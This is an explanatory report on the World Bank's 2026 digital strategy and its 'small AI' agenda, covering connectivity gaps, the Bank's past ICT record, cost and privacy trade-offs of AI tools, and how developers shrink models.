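# The World Bank's first digital strategy and its case for "small AI"

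## What the World Bank launched and the gap it is meant to close

On 20 October 2026, at a summit in Seoul, the World Bank Group launched what it calls its first digital strategy. The strategy has four priorities: wider connectivity, cheaper devices and data, digital services and skills, and help for countries that want to prepare for artificial intelligence. On AI, the Bank favours "small AI", its name for affordable tools that do a specific task under local conditions. At the launch, the World Bank (2026) gave examples of tools that help farmers spot plant diseases, support health workers or let a business manage its stock. Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, spoke of "the promise of small AI—AI for the people" in a statement published in full in Daily FT's *World Bank Group launches first digital strategy to expand access* (2026).

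South Korea's finance and science ministries hosted the summit with the Bank, according to the World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026). The Bank justifies the strategy mainly by the need for jobs. It expects 1.2 billion young people in developing countries to reach working age over the next 10 to 15 years, but only about 420 million new jobs for them.

### Loans, grants and guarantees

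The World Bank Group consists of institutions owned by governments. The oldest, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends mostly to the governments of middle-income countries. It raises the money by selling bonds. Because its member governments back it, it can borrow cheaply and lend the money on at a small margin. The International Development Association (IDA) serves the governments of the poorest countries. Donor governments refill its funds every three years, so it can make loans that last decades at little or no interest, and it gives grants to countries whose debts are already dangerous.

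Two other institutions deal with private business. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) lends to companies and buys shares in them. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures investors and lenders against political risks such as war, expropriation or a government breaking its contract. In a paper for the Development Committee (2025), a group of ministers who advise the Bank and the International Monetary Fund, the Bank said that IFC and MIGA draw in private investment and reward those who take risks.

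Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fibre cable to a country's provincial towns costs $100 million. The government could borrow the money and repay it with interest from later budgets, or receive a grant, which it would not have to repay. A guarantee is a promise to cover specified losses. In this case, a commercial bank could lend the $100 million to a phone company, and the guarantor would promise to cover, say, half of the bank's losses if the company defaults. If the company pays its debts, the only public expense is running the scheme. If it repays nothing, the guarantor owes $50 million. A small amount of public capital can therefore support a large amount of private lending. Guarantees also make totals harder to interpret, because some of the private lenders might have lent anyway.

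The Bank needs all of these instruments for a digital strategy because private companies build and run most mobile networks, while governments usually own identity registers, schools and clinics.

The rest of this report uses the Bank's income groups. Every July the Bank sorts the world's economies into four groups by national income per person: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. In the July 2025 list, low income meant up to about $1,100 a year, high income meant more than about $14,000, and the two middle groups were divided at about $4,500. Mozambique and Malawi are low-income, India is lower-middle, Brazil is upper-middle and South Korea is high-income.

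### Two billion people offline

At the launch, the Bank said that over 2 billion people were offline in 2025. It put internet use at 94 percent of the population in rich countries and only 23 percent in the low-income group. Both percentages match those in *Measuring digital development* (2025), the yearly statistics of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU put the offline total at 2.2 billion.

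Low-income countries account for only about a quarter of the world's offline people, although just 23 percent of their inhabitants are online, compared with 94 percent in high-income countries. Their combined population is roughly 700 million, so about 540 million people there are offline. Most of the other offline people live in middle-income countries, where IBRD loans and private operators matter more than IDA grants.

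Two weeks after the launch, ITU (2026) published newer estimates that put 2 billion people offline, with 32 percent of people online in low-income countries and 93 percent in high-income ones. Most of the nine-point rise in low-income countries, from 23 percent a year earlier, is probably a change in measurement. In 2025 internet use in the least developed countries, a United Nations category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group, was growing by 7.4 percent a year, which would raise 23 percent to only about 25. ITU also re-estimates earlier years with each edition (it has since cut the 2025 offline total to 2.1 billion), and countries move between income groups.

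People who are offline fall into two groups. Those in the coverage gap live where no broadband signal reaches, and those in the usage gap live within reach of a signal but do not use the internet. The World Bank's *@A Billion* (2026), which presents the Bank's goal of reaching a billion people by 2030, reports 228 million people without coverage and 2.2 billion offline. About nine in ten offline people therefore live within coverage, assuming that nobody without a signal gets online some other way, which is close to true. ITU's 2025 count is higher, at 312 million people beyond the reach of a 3G network or better.

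A third count comes from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. In GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), 58 percent of people use mobile internet on a device of their own, 38 percent live within coverage without doing so, and 4 percent have no coverage. A teenager who borrows a parent's phone is online in ITU's statistics and not in the GSMA's. This explains how GSMA (2026) could warn in September of three billion people offline when ITU's figure was nearer two. The definitions differ, yet the split between the two gaps hardly moves:

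| Source and year | Not online | No signal | Share of those not online who live within coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2026 | 2.2 billion | 228 million | 90% |
| ITU, 2025 | 2.2 billion | 312 million | 86% |
| ITU, 2026 | 2.0 billion | about 250 million | about 88% |
| GSMA, 2025 | 42% of people | 4% of people | 90% |

The poorest countries differ from these world averages. In the least developed countries, 12 percent of people had no mobile broadband signal in 2025 and 66 percent were offline, so about four in five offline people lived within coverage. Signal quality matters more. Only 56 percent of people in low-income countries had 4G coverage, and only 38 percent in their rural areas. If 3G is too slow to count, as many as 57 percent of offline people in low-income countries had no adequate network (44 percent of the population, out of the 77 percent who were offline). New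 masts and cables therefore still matter a good deal there, although the usage gap is much larger than the coverage gap worldwide.

Across Africa, networks cover 92 percent of the population, but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own device, a usage gap of 64 percentage points, according to GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026).

The Bank attributes non-use mainly to the cost of data and devices. Price data partly support this. ITU found that subscribers in low-income economies spend about 22 times as large a share of their income on a basic mobile data plan as subscribers in high-income economies. The World Bank's *Digital IDA In Focus* adds that entry-level devices are unaffordable for 2.9 billion people. That is more than the whole offline population, so it must include many people who are online anyway, by stretching their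 budget or sharing a phone. It is harder to establish whether cost matters more than a lack of skills or a lack of anything useful to do online. Only eight countries have given ITU an overall figure for digital skills, and in those countries the share of internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16 to 74 percent.

The Bank says that 1.4 billion of the 2.2 billion people offline are women, or 64 percent, which does not fit the ITU data. ITU estimates that 71 percent of women and 77 percent of men were online in 2025. There are about 4.1 billion women and girls in the world, so about 1.2 billion of them were offline. The same calculation for men gives about 950 million, and the two together are close to the known total. The Bank's figure would require only about 66 percent of women to be online, against 81 percent of men, which is a gap of 15 points instead of ITU's six. Women are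 a majority of the people offline, but their share is around 55 percent, and in the 2026 data their number is nearer 1.1 billion.

### The gap in AI use

There is also a gap in AI use among people who have internet access. According to the World Bank, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used generative AI, which produces text or images, by early 2025, compared with less than 1 percent in low-income countries. In April 2025, 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

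The gap in internet access widens the gap in AI use. In high-income countries, 94 percent of people are online and a quarter of them are users, which is a little under one person in four. In low-income countries, 23 percent are online and 0.7 percent of them are users, or about one person in 600. The ratio between rich and poor countries is roughly 35 to 1 among internet users and nearly 150 to 1 across whole populations.

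AI traffic is also unevenly distributed. Less than 1 percent of it goes to low-income countries, but those countries have under 3 percent of the world's internet users. Their AI traffic per internet user is less than half the world average, a much smaller shortfall than it appears from the 1 percent figure alone.

The adoption figures are also more than a year and a half old, and adoption is surely higher now. The Bank describes the gap as widening, which can be true in percentage points even if the ratio between rich and poor countries shrinks. For example, if use rose from 25 to 40 percent in rich countries and from 0.7 to 3 percent in poor ones, the gap would grow by almost 13 percentage points, but the ratio would fall from more than 35 to about 13.

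Lack of internet access alone cannot explain a gap among people who are already connected. The World Bank blames the design of the tools, most of which require reliable electricity, fast internet and large proprietary datasets. This is plausible, but the adoption figures do not isolate the effect of design, because income, schooling and language also differ between rich and poor countries and any of them could reduce chatbot use. Connection quality probably also contributes. In 2025 the average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country used 2.2 gigabytes a month, compared with 17.9 in a high-income country.

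### What an AI model is and where it runs

How much the connection matters depends on where the AI model runs. A model is in effect a very large formula. Given a photograph of a cassava leaf as a list of numbers, it combines them with its own stored numbers, called parameters, to produce a result such as an 83 percent probability of disease.

The parameters come from training, in which a program runs the model on thousands of photographs that experts have already labelled, measures how wrong each answer is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developers repeat this until the errors are small. Running the finished model on a new photograph, called inference, takes far less computation than training. But training is largely a one-off expense, while inference costs money every time someone uses the tool.

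Both jobs consist mostly of simple multiplications and additions, many of which can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video game graphics, do thousands of these calculations at once. The largest models train and run in data centres full of GPUs. People in the field call this hardware and its processing power "compute".

A model's size determines whether it can run on a phone. A leaf classifier may need only five million parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 10 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and a cheap phone has perhaps four gigabytes of working memory. The classifier can therefore run on the phone, even in a field with no signal, while the language model has to run in a data centre, and every question must be sent there and the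 answer sent back. A typed question takes a few kilobytes, which even a 3G connection can carry. Voice recordings and photographs take more data, and without a signal the phone can't reach the language model at all.

The leaf classifier is an example of predictive AI, which classifies things, such as diseased leaves, or forecasts events, such as a shop running out of rice. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code. A chatbot writes by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment of a word. The two types overlap, since a farmer can send the same leaf photograph to a chatbot and ask what is wrong with the plant. But a classifier is much easier to test, because it picks from a fixed list and a tester can score its picks against an expert's. Someone has to judge each of a chatbot's answers individually, because it can produce any answer, including fluent nonsense.

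The Bank's adoption figures cover only generative AI. They exclude other uses of AI, such as a disease classifier on a farmer's phone or a lender's automated scoring of a shopkeeper's loan application.

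## 2001 to 2025: the Bank's earlier digital policies

The World Bank Group had two strategies for information and communication technology (ICT), an older name for the field that covers phones, the internet, computers and software, before the digital strategy it launched in Seoul. The Group approved the first in September 2001, according to the World Bank Operations Evaluation Department's *Connecting with the Information Revolution* (2002), and published it the next year. The second ran from 2012 to 2015. The World Bank also had a regional strategy, *Connecting Sub-Saharan Africa* (2005).

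The claim to be first therefore depends on the word "digital". Even that isn't quite new, since a November 2024 World Bank speech mentioned a "Digital Transformation Strategy" for the Bank's internal services. O'Grady's *World Bank Group launches digital strategy for developing nations* reported that the 2026 strategy brings together the Group's public and private arms. IFC and MIGA already had roles in both ICT strategies, and from 2000 to 2010 Bank and IFC staff worked on ICT in a joint department.

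### The strategies of 2002 and 2012

Before 2001 several units of the Group gave advice on telecoms, sometimes in competition with one another. Staff drafted a strategy in 1996 but never finalized it. Telecoms projects could also meet their own targets without ending a country's shortage of phone lines. In 1993 the Bank's evaluators had found that these projects were among the best performers in its portfolio, yet phone service was still scarce and bad in most borrowing countries.

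*Information and Communication Technologies* (2002) set four aims for the World Bank Group: to help governments open their telecoms markets to competition, to extend networks, to teach people to use the technology, and to support "applications", such as a tax office's computer system. The Bank would advise on reform while IFC and MIGA drew in private investors. Most of the paper was about networks. The Bank thought that writing one detailed strategy for the use of computers in every sector would be a "Sisyphean endeavor".

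Ten years later, *ICT for Greater Development Impact* (2012) grouped the World Bank Group's work under three headings. "Connect" meant affordable broadband, "Transform" meant using technology to improve public services and let citizens check on their governments, and "Innovate" meant local IT industries and the skills they need. When that strategy ended, the Bank set out a broader approach to "disruptive technologies" in two papers, published in 2018 and 2019, instead of writing another ICT strategy.

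The clearest addition in 2026 is AI, which was not an aim of either ICT strategy. The cost of getting online has also become a higher priority. The Bank already wanted affordable broadband in 2012, but little of its lending dealt with affordability. The Independent Evaluation Group, which judges the World Bank Group's projects and reports directly to its board, counted 143 loans for digital inclusion, worth $13 billion, in fiscal years 2011 to 2021 (*Universal Digital Inclusion and Usage*, 2022). Only 20 of them addressed affordability. The count was preliminary and relied partly on a word search, so it probably missed some.

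### Success rates from 2003 to 2010

The fullest record of results is the Independent Evaluation Group's *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011), which covers fiscal years 2003 to 2010. In that time the World Bank Group put $4.2 billion into the ICT sector. Private investors put about $400 billion into telecoms in developing countries over roughly the same years. The Bank concentrated on rules because a law that let a second phone company into a market could bring in far more money than the Bank could lend.

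| Type of project | Share that met its objectives |
|---|---|
| IFC investments in telecoms companies | about 75% |
| Regulatory reform | 60% |
| Computer systems in government and public services | nearly 60% |
| Access for poor or underserved people | 30% |
| IFC investments in IT companies | about 25% |

Armenia is one of the successes in regulatory reform. With the Bank's help, it passed a new telecoms law in 2005 and licensed more operators, and mobile penetration rose from 10 percent that year to 85 percent in 2009. When reform failed, it was usually because the government did not really want it. Across developing countries, mobile phones spread faster where the World Bank Group had supported the sector, even after the evaluators adjusted for national income and country risk. That comparison can't fully separate the Bank's influence from governments' own intentions, because governments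 that already plan to reform are more likely to ask for help.

The 60 percent figure is based on uneven records. Much of the support for reform came as budget loans, which the Bank pays out once a government has taken agreed steps. These loans did better than ordinary project loans (71 percent against 50), but 52 percent of them had no indicator of results in the ICT sector.

Computer systems were by far the most common type of project. About 1,300 of the Bank's projects, or 74 percent, had an ICT component, ranging from a national tax system to billing software for a city's rubbish collection. The success rate of nearly 60 percent includes components still under way that the evaluators expected to succeed. In projects to improve public administration, more than 70 percent of these components had substantial delays or had to change along the way, and some were cancelled. Almost half of the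 projects had design faults that could affect the outcome, such as too many parts, weak support from the agency that was supposed to use the system, or no plan for changing how its staff worked. Slow purchasing rules made these problems worse because ICT equipment quickly becomes outdated.

In its 2012 strategy the World Bank gave the success rate as 59 percent and noted that companies and governments elsewhere reported success in 50 to 70 percent of ICT projects, often under easier conditions. The comparison is a fair defence of the Bank's competence, but the rate still means that a government borrowing for a computer system should expect roughly a two-in-five chance of disappointment. The digital services and AI tools in the 2026 strategy are largely systems of this kind.

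IFC's investments in IT companies received a low score, but its returns overall were positive. It invested as a venture capital fund does, expecting most companies to disappoint and a few to earn enough to make up for them. One of its successes was a company often called "Russia's Google". The gap in skills training is more serious. Skills were one of the four aims of 2002, but only 12 of the Bank's projects in those eight years included training in ICT.

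### Why subsidised access did worse than reform

The access projects were meant for places where phone companies saw no profit. Most of the 24 investment projects used output-based aid, in which a government asks companies to bid for the smallest subsidy at which they would serve a district, then pays the winner as it delivers the service. This method is in theory cheap and hard to abuse, but the schemes took so long to set up that companies had often already begun serving the districts without a subsidy.

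In 2006 the Bank approved a rural development loan to Guatemala that included $15.7 million for phone and internet services in the countryside. The loan needed approval from Guatemala's congress and took 18 months to take effect. Amending it to pay for the office that would run the scheme took another 12 months. Three agencies shared the work, and a change of government delayed it further. Meanwhile, mobile subscriptions in the country grew from 8 million to 18 million, and private companies began serving the project area on their own. The government then cancelled the project's subsidy. In the same period IFC, another part of the World Bank Group, had lent money to the Guatemalan mobile operator Comcel, helping to finance the growth that made the Bank's project unnecessary.

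In Bangladesh, too, the Bank supported reform and planned a programme for universal access. Mobile penetration rose from under 1 percent to 46 percent by 2010, and the access component was dropped as redundant. LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012) concluded that general reforms had succeeded, and that in some cases their success contributed to the failure of the targeted projects.

So the 30 percent partly reflects how well reform worked. The Independent Evaluation Group counted seven projects in which the Bank's money was no longer needed because private coverage had grown or the government had accumulated its own funds. If all seven were among the 24 and counted as failures, leaving them out would raise the success rate for subsidies to between 40 and 50 percent, still below the rate for reform.

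Some of the remaining failures were administrative. Brazil collected about $4 billion in a universal service fund but did not spend it on universal service because it lacked rules for how to do so. Pakistan did better by giving its fund to a professionally managed non-profit company. The company committed over 60 percent of the money it had collected within four years and extended phone service to remote villages. Chile used a redesigned fund to bring the internet to rural areas. So subsidies can work if the body in charge can run an auction and pay on time.

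It is debatable how far the lesson applies to 2026. In the 2000s, companies were discovering that poor customers could be profitable. Handsets got cheaper, prepaid cards let people buy a few minutes at a time, and average monthly revenue per user in developing countries fell from about $20 in 2002 to $5 in 2010 as poorer people signed up. Today most offline people already live within range of a signal, so new masts are less likely to make a subsidy for smartphones or data unnecessary. Falling phone prices still could, and some of the subsidy would go to people who would have bought a phone anyway.

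Savings on the network also don't reach customers in full. After the EASSy undersea cable, which IFC helped to finance, began service along the East African coast, wholesale broadband prices there fell by 90 percent, according to the World Bank, but retail prices for fast internet fell by only 30 percent. Other cables reached the region at about the same time, so even the retail decline can't be attributed to EASSy alone.

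### Digital dividends and their conditions

By the mid-2010s, phones and the internet had spread much faster than the benefits the Bank expected from them. Its *World Development Report 2016: Digital Dividends* examined why. The Independent Evaluation Group summarised the report as finding that digital technology had boosted growth, widened opportunities and improved services, but that its total effect had fallen short and was unevenly spread.

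The Bank argued that technology brings benefits only where "analog complements" support it: regulation that lets firms compete, workers with the right skills, and institutions that are accountable to the public. Serving one more customer online costs almost nothing, which favours the biggest firm, so a monopoly tends to form unless regulation protects competition. Software takes over routine work and makes skilled workers more productive, which widens inequality where few people have the skills. An unaccountable government can use its databases to control citizens rather than serve them.

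Suppose parents can report absent teachers through a phone app. If the district office acts on the reports, attendance may improve. If the office has no power over teachers, or does not want to use it, the app records absences accurately but does not reduce them.

The argument fits the evaluators' findings on government computer systems, which did best where the government was committed and someone senior championed the change. But it is hard to prove wrong, because after any failure somebody can name a complement that was missing. It is a useful guide only if the Bank decides beforehand which complements a project needs and checks for them. In 2012 the Bank had planned a similar check, a quick diagnosis of each country's readiness, but only for countries that were interested.

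Looking back on a 2021 evaluation, the Independent Evaluation Group wrote that the Bank was well prepared to give advice and attract finance for new technology, but less ready to help countries teach the skills for a changing economy. The group also wrote that the Bank lacked some of the staff it needed and gave its employees too little reason to take risks or work across departments.

### The digital vice presidency and the move to Seoul

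Cooperation between departments had become harder after 2010, when the Group dissolved its joint ICT department. The evaluators warned at the time that the people who advised governments and the people who invested in companies might stop talking to each other. In March 2024 the Bank moved back towards a central unit when Ajay Banga promised a new vice presidency for digital work at its first Global Digital Summit, in Washington. A vice presidency is a large operational unit in the Bank.

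Edwards (2024), in *World Bank embraces digital transformation*, reported that when asked whether the 600 million Africans without electricity should come first, Banga replied, "There is no tradeoff," because another 1.5 billion people had electricity but no digital access. The two groups need different things, but those needs may still compete for money, because a poor country that borrows for broadband has less room to borrow for power lines. Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, welcomed the new unit and asked for systematic monitoring of whether digital projects make services easier and cheaper to use. The evaluators had found much the same gap in monitoring in 2011.

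In July 2024 the World Bank named Sangbu Kim its first Vice President for Digital Transformation, starting on 3 September (World Bank, 2024). Kim had helped draw up South Korea's national plans for broadband and online government, and later worked for the Korean phone company LG Uplus and for Google, which is now a partner of the Bank. In the World Bank's *Evolving to create digital pathways for all*, Kim described a programme that combines loans and guarantees from the Bank with IFC's investments and MIGA's insurance. Much of it concerns digital public infrastructure, meaning the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public and private services run on. About 850 million people have no official identity document, which can prevent them from opening a bank account or receiving government benefits.

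At the second summit, in March 2025, the World Bank (2025) announced a scheme, with money from the Gates Foundation, to make connections affordable for women and teach them digital skills. The scheme supports a larger goal, set in October 2024, of bringing broadband to 300 million more women by 2030. If all of them were new to the internet, they would make up about a quarter of the women who were offline in 2025. The Bank credits seven regional broadband projects with new or improved access for 112 million people, both men and women, over 15 years. Those projects were only part of its work, but the new goal requires a much faster pace.

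South Korea's role grew in December 2025, when the Bank and the Korean government opened a joint Global Digital Knowledge Center. According to the World Bank's *New Korea-based Center to Promote Innovation, Job Creation and Inclusive Digital Growth* (2025), the center works with Korean agencies and companies to train officials and advise governments on data infrastructure, online public services and the digital economy, including the use of AI in all three. Korea's finance ministry, which represented the government at the launch in Seoul, later co-hosted the October 2026 summit. The partnership and Kim's career probably explain why the Bank chose Seoul for its new strategy.

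Ji-young Choi, a deputy minister at Korea's finance ministry, said that the digital industry had helped the country avoid the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich. But Korea already had good schools and reliable electricity when it built its broadband network. The Bank's 2016 argument implies that a country without these should expect less from the same technology.

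## Late 2025 to mid-2026: what small AI means and how it works

A country can buy software much faster than it can build schools, power lines and capable institutions. With small AI, the Bank proposes choosing software that depends less on all three. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the term moved from a blog post to the centre of the Bank's AI policy and gained several meanings.

### How the phrase reached the Bank

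Others were already contrasting large and small AI. Defense One (2024) reported that some practitioners thought talk of "big AI" was drowning out approaches that would be more useful to particular groups. One was Pete Warden, who ran Useful Sensors, a startup that puts AI into small devices. In September 2024, a group at Berkeley had written that smaller models made for one task commonly beat large general ones at it.

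The Bank was using the phrase "small AI" by September 2025, when Sangbu Kim and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, a director in Kim's vice presidency, wrote the World Bank blog post *Small AI, big impact*. They described small AI as affordable, accessible and specific to its context, and contrasted it with large language models that run on supercomputers. At the Bank's Annual Meetings in October, senior managing director Axel van Trotsenburg spoke of its promise for farmers and small businesses, in GZERO Media's *Axel van Trotsenburg reflects on his 37-year career at the World Bank*.

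That month the Bank also interviewed Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, about the term. In *How to Make AI More Useful*, Chakravorti (2025) argued that companies would spend close to $3 trillion on Big AI by 2029 and that Big AI seemed headed for a crash. He wanted the world to shift to small AI with "good enough" power. The Bank's case for small AI doesn't depend on a crash, and a crash might even hurt it, because most small language models build on the work of companies that make large ones.

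In November 2025 the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* defined small AI more fully. A small AI tool has a narrow local purpose, learns from a small specialised dataset, can work offline on a phone or laptop, usually adapts a model someone else has trained, and costs little to run. In the foreword, van Trotsenburg mentioned a "new World Bank Group digital strategy" with AI readiness as a core pillar, eleven months before its launch in Seoul.

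Ajay Banga then promoted the idea at Davos in January 2026. He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that large language models need computing power, electricity, huge amounts of data and skilled people, and that very few countries outside the rich world, except perhaps India and China, have all of these. He said small AI was "running on phones with local compute" and had "no negative job consequences". The claim about jobs is too strong, because small AI includes many kinds of tools. An app that identifies leaf diseases would mostly be used where there are few farm advisers, but a tool that answers customers in a local language could replace a call-centre worker.

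Nicole Goldin made a similar case that month in the United Nations University's *Small AI, Big Results*, but without the promise about jobs. The Bank later cited Goldin and Chakravorti together when it explained the term.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February, the Bank held events on growth, health systems, and access to computing power and data. It had also opened an online collection of more than 100 AI uses from over 65 countries, which the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) presents. A Bank director sat on a panel about small AI, and Digital Watch's *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change* (2026) has the transcript. The moderator, Alpan Rawal of the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, first described small AI as cheap models that need little data and run on local devices. Rawal then widened the term to any AI that makes a real difference to people and respects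 their local context, saying that "anything like that could rightly be called small AI."

In April, the World Bank's policy brief *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defined small AI as "practical, affordable solutions that run on everyday devices" and solve local problems where infrastructure and skills are limited. In May, Jieun Choi, a senior economist at the Bank, wrote in *Small AI to Big AI* (2026) that the Bank's digital and AI strategy emphasised small AI. Korea, which would host the strategy's launch, centred its own policy on big AI.

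### The four Cs

The 2025 report also set out what a country needs before it can use AI widely. The Bank calls these foundations the four Cs:

- Connectivity covers broadband, electricity and devices.
- Compute covers chips, servers and data centres, including those that a country rents through the cloud.
- Context means data and content that fit local conditions, such as photographs of local crops or text in a local language.
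- Competency means digital skills, from using an app to building a model.

Poor countries are short of all four. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre infrastructure, according to the United Nations University. Low-income countries have less than 1 percent of the world's ICT specialists, while China, the United States and India together have 57 percent. The World Bank cited a survey in which 40 percent of the African universities surveyed had not updated their ICT courses in more than five years.

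Small AI needs less connectivity and compute if the model runs on the phone. It also needs less data, but the data must be local, and poor countries often lack local data. A cassava disease classifier can learn from thousands of photographs instead of trillions of words, but if nobody has photographed and labelled the region's diseased cassava, developers can't simply download a substitute.

The four Cs include skills, which the Bank had stressed in 2016, but leave out accountable institutions and competition between firms, which it had also stressed. The Bank put AI governance in its diagram of the framework but left discussion of it to a separate publication. Even with all four Cs in place, the app for reporting absent teachers described earlier would change nothing if the district office ignored the reports.

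The Bank called investment in the four Cs a "no-regret" strategy. This is close to true for electricity and broadband, because people will use them whatever happens to AI. It is less true of compute, because AI chips lose their value within years. The Bank itself advises the least prepared countries to rely mostly on foreign data centres and cloud services.

### Three kinds of small

The World Bank's flagship *World Development Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that "what makes AI small can vary". It applies the term to language models with relatively few parameters, tools that do one narrow task, and services that people reach from a basic phone while a large model runs in the cloud.

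Bank officials have moved between these meanings. In Davos, Banga described models that run on phones. In Singapore in May, according to the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, he said that emerging markets really need "applications. And that's what I call small AI." Two days before the Seoul launch, Paschal Donohoe, a managing director of the Bank, again described compact models that run on phones in local languages, according to Stan (2026) in *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries*.

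Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana use over WhatsApp, shows how much the meanings of "small AI" have diverged. In 2025 the Bank cited it as an example of what small AI can do without large language models, but in the 2026 report the Bank classified it as a large model in the cloud.

The differences matter to anyone who pays for a tool or trusts it with data. The table compares three of the Bank's examples.

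| | PROMPTS | Nuru | Ask Viamo Anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Answers mothers' questions in Swahili by text | Diagnoses crop disease from a photograph | Answers spoken questions over a phone call |
| Model | Small language model on its own server | Narrow classifier on the phone | Large language model in the cloud |
| Main running cost | Server, staff and text messages | Updates and support | Model fees and call time |
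| Who can receive the user's data | Phone company and operator of the service | Nobody, unless the app uploads it | Phone company, operator and model provider |
| What the user needs | Signal for a text | Smartphone, no signal | Signal for a call |
| Dependence on a model supplier | Low once the operator has a copy | Low once the app is on the phone | High |

The World Bank notes that a commercial service is cheaper when use is light, while running one's own model pays off as use grows. If a good cloud model costs 0.4 cents per answer and a server for an open-weight model costs $1,000 a month, the server becomes cheaper above 250,000 answers a month. But prices for less capable models have fallen very far. At five cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), a 400-token answer costs 0.002 cents, and the server becomes cheaper only above 50 million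 answers a month. Sending the answer by text message would then cost far more than generating it. For a simple chatbot, privacy and independence are now better reasons than cost to run one's own model.

Privacy depends on where the calculation happens. If a classifier runs on the phone, a farmer's photograph can stay there. An organisation with its own server can keep patients' questions in the country. A cloud model's provider has to receive each question in readable form to answer it, often on a computer abroad. In Singapore, Banga warned that governments would come to treat data as a matter of national security, and that countries could not count on companies based in five countries to serve them forever. He was arguing against reliance on big AI, but the objection applies equally to a tutor or voice service that sends its questions to one of those companies.

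"Offline" can also mean either that a tool works without a connection or only that its user doesn't need the internet. Nuru needs no connection when the farmer takes the photograph. Callers to Ask Viamo Anything need a phone signal, but not the internet, a smartphone or the ability to read. The service itself needs the internet. In a typical voice service, one program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. If the first program transcribes the name of a medicine incorrectly, the language model may give a fluent answer about the wrong medicine.

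The supplier of a closed model can raise its price, withdraw it or replace it with a new version. A replacement may be better on average and still behave differently on the questions that matter to a clinic that uses the model, so the clinic has to test its tool again. With an open-weight model, the clinic can keep the version it tested, but it has to maintain the model itself and still depends on someone else for better models. The share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank.

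A narrow tool on a phone can also come from a powerful supplier. Google built Banga's favourite example of small AI, a farm platform in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh where farmers photograph diseased leaves.

### Can the term guide spending?

A ministry of agriculture with $5 million might have three proposals that all qualify as small AI. Most of the money for a leaf classifier would go to taking photographs and paying agronomists to label them. An assistant in the national language would need text, GPU time and a server. A telephone advice line that uses a foreign cloud model could open within months, but the ministry would have to pay for calls and model fees every month for as long as farmers used it. A development loan can pay for the photographs once, but the ministry has to find the money for the phone line after the loan runs out.

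The word "small" does not help the ministry choose, and it can mislead funders. Alonge (2026), in *What the Global South Teaches Silicon Valley About Deploying AI Responsibly*, described grant-makers who heard "small AI" and concluded that $500,000 should be enough to build it. Alonge founded RxAll, which makes a handheld sensor that helps pharmacists detect counterfeit medicines, and has raised more than $11 million from investors. Alonge wrote that fitting the company's model onto an Android phone was harder than running it in the cloud, because the engineers had to work out which parameters they could remove. Alonge estimated that the model was 30 percent of the problem and that the rest was power, connections for updates, trained operators and regulation. That figure is one practitioner's estimate, and Alonge sells such tools and gains if funders pay more for them. But the basic point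 about cost is sound, because collecting data and testing a tool in clinics cost about the same whether the model takes up ten megabytes or ten gigabytes.

The term does exclude frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A finance minister who accepts the case for small AI therefore has a reason to refuse such a project, which is useful guidance for countries tempted by national prestige. Under Rawal's wider definition, however, even a frontier model might qualify if it were trained to respect local context.

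For choosing among projects that qualify as small AI, the Bank's more specific advice is more useful than the label. Its 2026 report recommends that governments favour tools that run offline and keep data in the country over those that top model rankings. By that standard, Rori and Ask Viamo Anything, two of the report's five examples of small AI, would normally score badly. They may still be good purchases, since they reach people who have no smartphone or only a cheap one. A funder would learn less from asking whether a model is small than from asking where it runs, who can withdraw it, who will test it and what each use will cost at the expected volume.

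### How developers make a model smaller

Developers can train a narrow classifier from scratch, or start from a general image model and retrain it on local photographs. The World Bank considers either approach far easier than building a small language model, which still takes a lot of computing power and broad safety tests. Makers of small language models therefore build on larger ones, commonly by combining three techniques.

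Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose both have to continue the sentence "The leaves have brown…". The teacher gives a probability of 70 percent to "spots", 20 percent to "streaks" and 10 percent to "edges". The student gives 50, 10 and 40 percent. A program measures the mismatch by multiplying each of the teacher's probabilities by the negative logarithm of the student's and adding up the results:

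0.7 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 0.92 ≈ 1.04

The lowest possible score here is about 0.80, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. The program adjusts the student's parameters to lower the score and repeats this over millions of sentences. Ordinary training would show the student only the word that came next. Distillation also shows it that "streaks" was a reasonable alternative and "edges" a weaker one, so it learns more from each sentence.

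This version requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Developers without it can generate many answers with the teacher and train the student on that text, although providers of closed models often forbid customers to build competing models this way. In both cases the student inherits the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher is poor at Hausa, the student will be too.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a health service's questions and approved answers in Swahili. PROMPTS runs on UlizaLlama, which the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health made by adapting Meta's open-weight Llama. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, also began as an open model from Meta. The Indian company Sarvam instead trained a model from scratch, using chips that India's national AI programme supplied.

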